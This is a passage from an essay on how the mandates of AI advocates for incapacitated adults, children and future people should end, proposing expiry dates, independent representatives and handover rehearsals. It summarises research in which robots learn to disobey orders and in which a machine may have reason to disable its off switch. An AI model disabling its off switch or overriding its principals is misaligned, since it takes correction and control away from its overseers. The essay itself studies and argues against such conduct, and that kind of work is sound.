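A client who cannot communicate is a harder case, because her silence is the same whether the advocate serves her well or badly. When a human's response has no connection with what is good for her, waiting for it cannot be better for her than the better of the AI's other two options, acting without waiting or switching itself off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) takes human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about human preferences, but people who have not been born have no behaviour to observe.

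*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied a robot that learns from a person's orders. It obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders it calculated were best for her. The less rational the person, the more the robot eventually gained by disobeying.

Milli and colleagues also found that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something the person cares about. For example, an advocate might measure a client's health, money and safety, but not how much she values living unsupervised. It would treat her request to leave as a mistake, because leaving would make her worse off on everything it measures. The researchers concluded that designers should make systems err on the side of obedience for now.

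A judge, instead of the client, could have the power to switch off the AI advocate. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the human and the machine each see only part of the situation, the machine can have reason to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational. This might apply when the advocate has ten years of conversations with the client and the judge has read only a short report.

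These are mathematical models of idealised machines, and Neth notes that nothing in current AI designs obviously matches them. A company can also train a model to prioritise instructions according to who gives them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command made up of OpenAI, the developers who build on its models, and users. In the April version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), neither developers nor users could override the company's own rules.

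The advantage of this ranking is that the model can obey a client without first judging her rational. But the client would rank below two companies, and the ranking does not include a judge. A court would probably have to direct its order at the provider anyway. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be legal agents under common law.

### Seven rules

The end of a mandate should therefore not depend on whether the advocate thinks the client still needs it. Each rule below addresses a failure in Spears's case. Some are based on existing guardianship law, but applying any of these rules to an AI advocate is an inference.

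| Rule | Failure it answers | Existing law it borrows from |
|---|---|---|
| The mandate ends on a set date unless a court renews it | The permanent order had no end date | California's mental-health conservatorships |
| Whoever wants to continue must prove the need | Spears probably had to prove she no longer needed a conservator | California's 2021 reform |
| A separate representative argues for what the client says she wants | Her court-appointed lawyer never petitioned to end the conservatorship | California's 2021 reform |
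| Someone else judges capacity, on evidence the advocate did not select | Her first lawyer helped establish that she could not hire another | None |
| The client can complain in private | Her requests in 2014 and 2016 went through other people | California's 2022 reform, in part |
| Pay does not rise with the length of the mandate | Her conservators earned salaries and commissions only while it lasted | None |
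| Someone regularly tests a plan for handing over | Her business came to depend on the conservators | None |

Default expiry works only if the mandate has a purpose that someone can check. Benthall and Shekman advise designers to limit a fiduciary AI system to one context. A mandate to pay a man's bills while he recovers from a stroke can end when he recovers, but a mandate to "look after his interests" has no such endpoint. Sim and colleagues leave open when an AI advocate's role should start and end, but they propose that developers specify what information can change its decisions and who may supply it.

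The burden of proof would matter most when records are missing. If a provider refused to disclose its conversations with a client because they contained trade secrets, it could not use them to prove that she still needed the service, and the mandate would end. A public official would also need the power to apply for renewal, because clients without relatives would otherwise depend on the provider to do it.

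The advocate's provider should neither choose nor pay the separate representative, which could be a person or a system. Paying the representative with public money is simplest, but the client could also pay, as long as the advocate had no control over the payments. If the client cannot express any wish, the representative could still challenge the evidence for renewal.

Judging capacity is harder because the advocate would hold most of the relevant evidence. An assessor could choose conversations at random from the full record and meet the client without the advocate. Sim and colleagues suggest that the system log its reasons for major changes, which would help the assessor find important moments. But the advocate would write that log, so it should not replace the random sample of conversations.

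A complaints line has to work for people who struggle to use one. A client who speaks only through the advocate's software would need a different device or a human interpreter, and someone should visit her in person. Some complaints would be about minor matters, such as lunch. A short conversation could establish that, and having one unnecessarily would be much less harmful than missing a request to end the mandate.

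### Pay that does not depend on staying

Erickson proposes that an AI system serving as a fiduciary should disclose a conflict of interest, avoid it or decline to help. Disclosure does little for someone who can't change providers. A fixed public contract to serve everyone in a region who needs an advocate would work better, because the provider would lose no income when a client recovered.

A fixed contract tempts a provider to do the opposite and drop clients who take up a lot of time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives a definition that covers both dangers: a well-designed system can be safely turned off, neither blocks nor forces its own shutdown, and does its job effectively until then. By the same standard, a contract should give the provider nothing to gain from keeping or losing a client, and someone else should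 check that the provider isn't neglecting the clients it has.

### Rehearsing the handover

The advocate could be switched off for a week each year while a named person took over. Banks and hospitals would have to accept that person's instructions. If they refused, or if nobody could read the advocate's files, the court would find out before it needed to end the mandate in an emergency.

The rehearsal could also provide evidence about the client. If a man paid his own bills that week with a little help from his sister, the judge would learn that he could do it without the advocate, which no record of the advocate's successes could show. One good week would justify a longer trial, though it would not prove that he could manage for a year.

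The successor would need readable files and permission to see them. Benthall and Shekman list making systems work with one another among the duties of companies that manage people's data under the Data Governance Act, a European law. Erickson's fiduciary would not normally share private information with third parties without the user's explicit permission. When the mandate begins, the client, or the court on her behalf, should therefore decide what a successor may see.

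### What default expiry would cost

Default expiry will sometimes end a mandate that a client still needs. If a needed mandate has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly lapsing at each renewal, perhaps because someone misses a deadline, about 40 per cent of needed mandates would lapse at least once over ten renewals (1 − 0.95¹⁰). By comparison, if a court wrongly renewed unneeded mandates 20 per cent of the time, only 0.8 per cent of them would remain in force after three renewals (0.2³).

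These inputs are illustrative. If a court reads the same misleading evidence at each renewal, up to 20 per cent of unneeded mandates could survive all three.

The length of each term determines how a court balances the two errors. The table uses the same error rates and assumes that, on average, a client stops needing the advocate halfway through a term.

| Length of term | Renewals in ten years | Needed mandates that lapse at least once | Average time an unneeded mandate continues |
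|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 | 64 per cent | 4.5 months |
| 1 year | 10 | 40 per cent | 9 months |
| 3 years | 3 | 14 per cent | 2 years 3 months |
| 5 years | 2 | 10 per cent | 3 years 9 months |

Short emergency extensions would greatly reduce the harm from wrongful lapses. If extensions reversed nine out of ten wrongful lapses within days, only about 5 per cent of needed mandates would have a longer gap over ten yearly renewals. But the court extended Spears's temporary conservatorship four times before making it permanent. An emergency extension should therefore last a few weeks at most, and a judge should have to hold a full hearing before granting another.

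### A child who will grow up

An AI advocate's mandate is easiest to end when the advocate represents a child. The law already ends a child's guardianship automatically at the age of majority, and the advocate's mandate could end on the same day.

Control could pass to the child earlier, in stages. A toddler should not be able to shut off the advocate, but a twelve-year-old could complain directly to her separate representative, and a sixteen-year-old could end the advocate's role in choosing her school. If she wanted to keep the system she grew up with when she turned eighteen, she could sign her own contract for it, but it would no longer have authority to speak for her without instructions.

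She should also be able to delete the record of her childhood conversations. Erickson lists a "right to be forgotten" among the things users could expect from a fiduciary system. If she has a disability that prevents her from taking over, someone would have to apply for a new adult mandate and prove that she needs it.

### An adult who may recover

An AI advocate for a stroke patient who is likely to improve should serve short terms, perhaps of a year or less. The terms could be three years for someone with advanced dementia, who is very unlikely to recover.

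The most difficult dispute would arise when a client's present wishes conflict with her earlier ones. One participant in Sim and colleagues' study thought doctors should respect choices she had made while clear-minded. Another was unsure whether an agent should keep following her earlier instructions or change with her as she aged.

Suppose a man expects to be confused after an operation, so he tells his AI advocate beforehand to ignore any later request to switch it off. If that instruction were binding, he could never end the mandate himself, even after a full recovery. He should be able to give instructions about his treatment in advance, but not give up his right to a hearing. At the hearing, his representative would argue for what he wants now, and the judge could consider the earlier instruction as evidence.

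### People who can never take over

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes that AI systems represent people in local government proceedings they have no time to attend. The paper argues that even a system that only alerted people to relevant proposals would help. Living clients can read an alert, disagree with it and cancel the service, but future people cannot. Nor can anyone bring evidence that future people have recovered, as someone could for a person under conservatorship.

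Somebody living now would have to petition to end the mandate of an advocate for future people. If anyone could petition, companies would be tempted to attack an advocate that opposed their projects, but if only the government could, the decision would rest with the body the advocate was most likely to criticise. A reasonable compromise would be to accept petitions from a parliamentary committee or a large enough group of citizens. The separate representative would have no expressed wishes to argue for, so at each renewal it could make the best case that the advocate was misrepresenting future people.

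It is also unclear how to tell when an advocate's purpose has been met. The mandate could be tied to a decision. For example, an advocate for people who will live near a nuclear waste store could lose its mandate once the government makes a final decision to approve or reject the site.

Another option is to limit the mandate to people born in certain years. An advocate appointed in 2030 might represent those born between 2040 and 2060. It would stop speaking for each person when they turned eighteen, so its mandate would end in 2078. From 2058, the first to reach adulthood could say whether the advocate had predicted their wishes correctly, and could petition to end the mandate early. Anyone who wanted an advocate for later generations would have to obtain a new mandate and answer for mistakes made under the old one.

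This would give the mandate an end, but no client could object as an adult for its first 28 years, and by then many of the decisions it had influenced would be irreversible.

### When renewal becomes a formality

Frequent renewal could become a formality. If judges renewed 90 per cent of unneeded mandates at each review instead of 20 per cent, 73 per cent would still be in force after three reviews, and each would appear to have been carefully examined three times.

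The number of clients makes this likely. If an AI system had a million clients and each needed a one-hour hearing every year, the hearings would require about 670 judges working 1,500 hours each. A court without those judges would probably decide most cases on paper, using documents the advocate had helped write.

Fewer, more thorough renewals would be better than yearly ones that nobody reads. A court could use three-year terms for most clients and investigate a random sample in between. It should also publish how often it refuses renewal. If independent research suggested that 2 per cent of clients recovered each year, and the court refused only 0.1 per cent of yearly renewals, it would be missing nearly all the clients who had recovered.

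### Removal by the people the advocate opposes

Making an advocate easy to remove can defeat its purpose. One woman in Sim and colleagues' study said she might prefer the agent's decision to that of relatives "that want you to live no matter what". A man described panicking in his mother's last hours and telling the doctor the opposite of what she had wanted. If he could have switched off her advocate at the bedside, it might have been no use to her.

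*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) considers when a machine should refuse a human's order. It also points out that machines make mistakes, so human operators should sometimes reject a refusal. For an AI advocate, this leaves open which humans should have the final say.

It is probably best to let an opponent request the advocate's removal but not decide it. The son could get an urgent hearing before a judge with no stake in the result. If the judge suspended the advocate, a human representative would take over at once, so his mother would still have someone to speak for her. The advocate could report what she had said about her treatment, but it should not argue for keeping its own role or do anything to delay the order.

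Under this arrangement, the advocate's independence would come from the law rather than from software that resists being switched off. People can correct a bad law more safely than they can overpower a machine that is wrong about its client. The disadvantage is that a judge will sometimes remove an advocate that was right.

There may be no neutral judge to decide whether to end the mandate of an advocate for future people. A legislature would create and fund the advocate, and could abolish it for opposing a popular policy. A constitution could require two votes to abolish it, with an election in between, but that would also protect an advocate that had badly misjudged what future people would want. If the mandate expired by default, a government could get rid of a troublesome advocate even more easily, by doing nothing. The law could at least require a recorded vote before the mandate expired,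 so that the government had to defend its decision in public.
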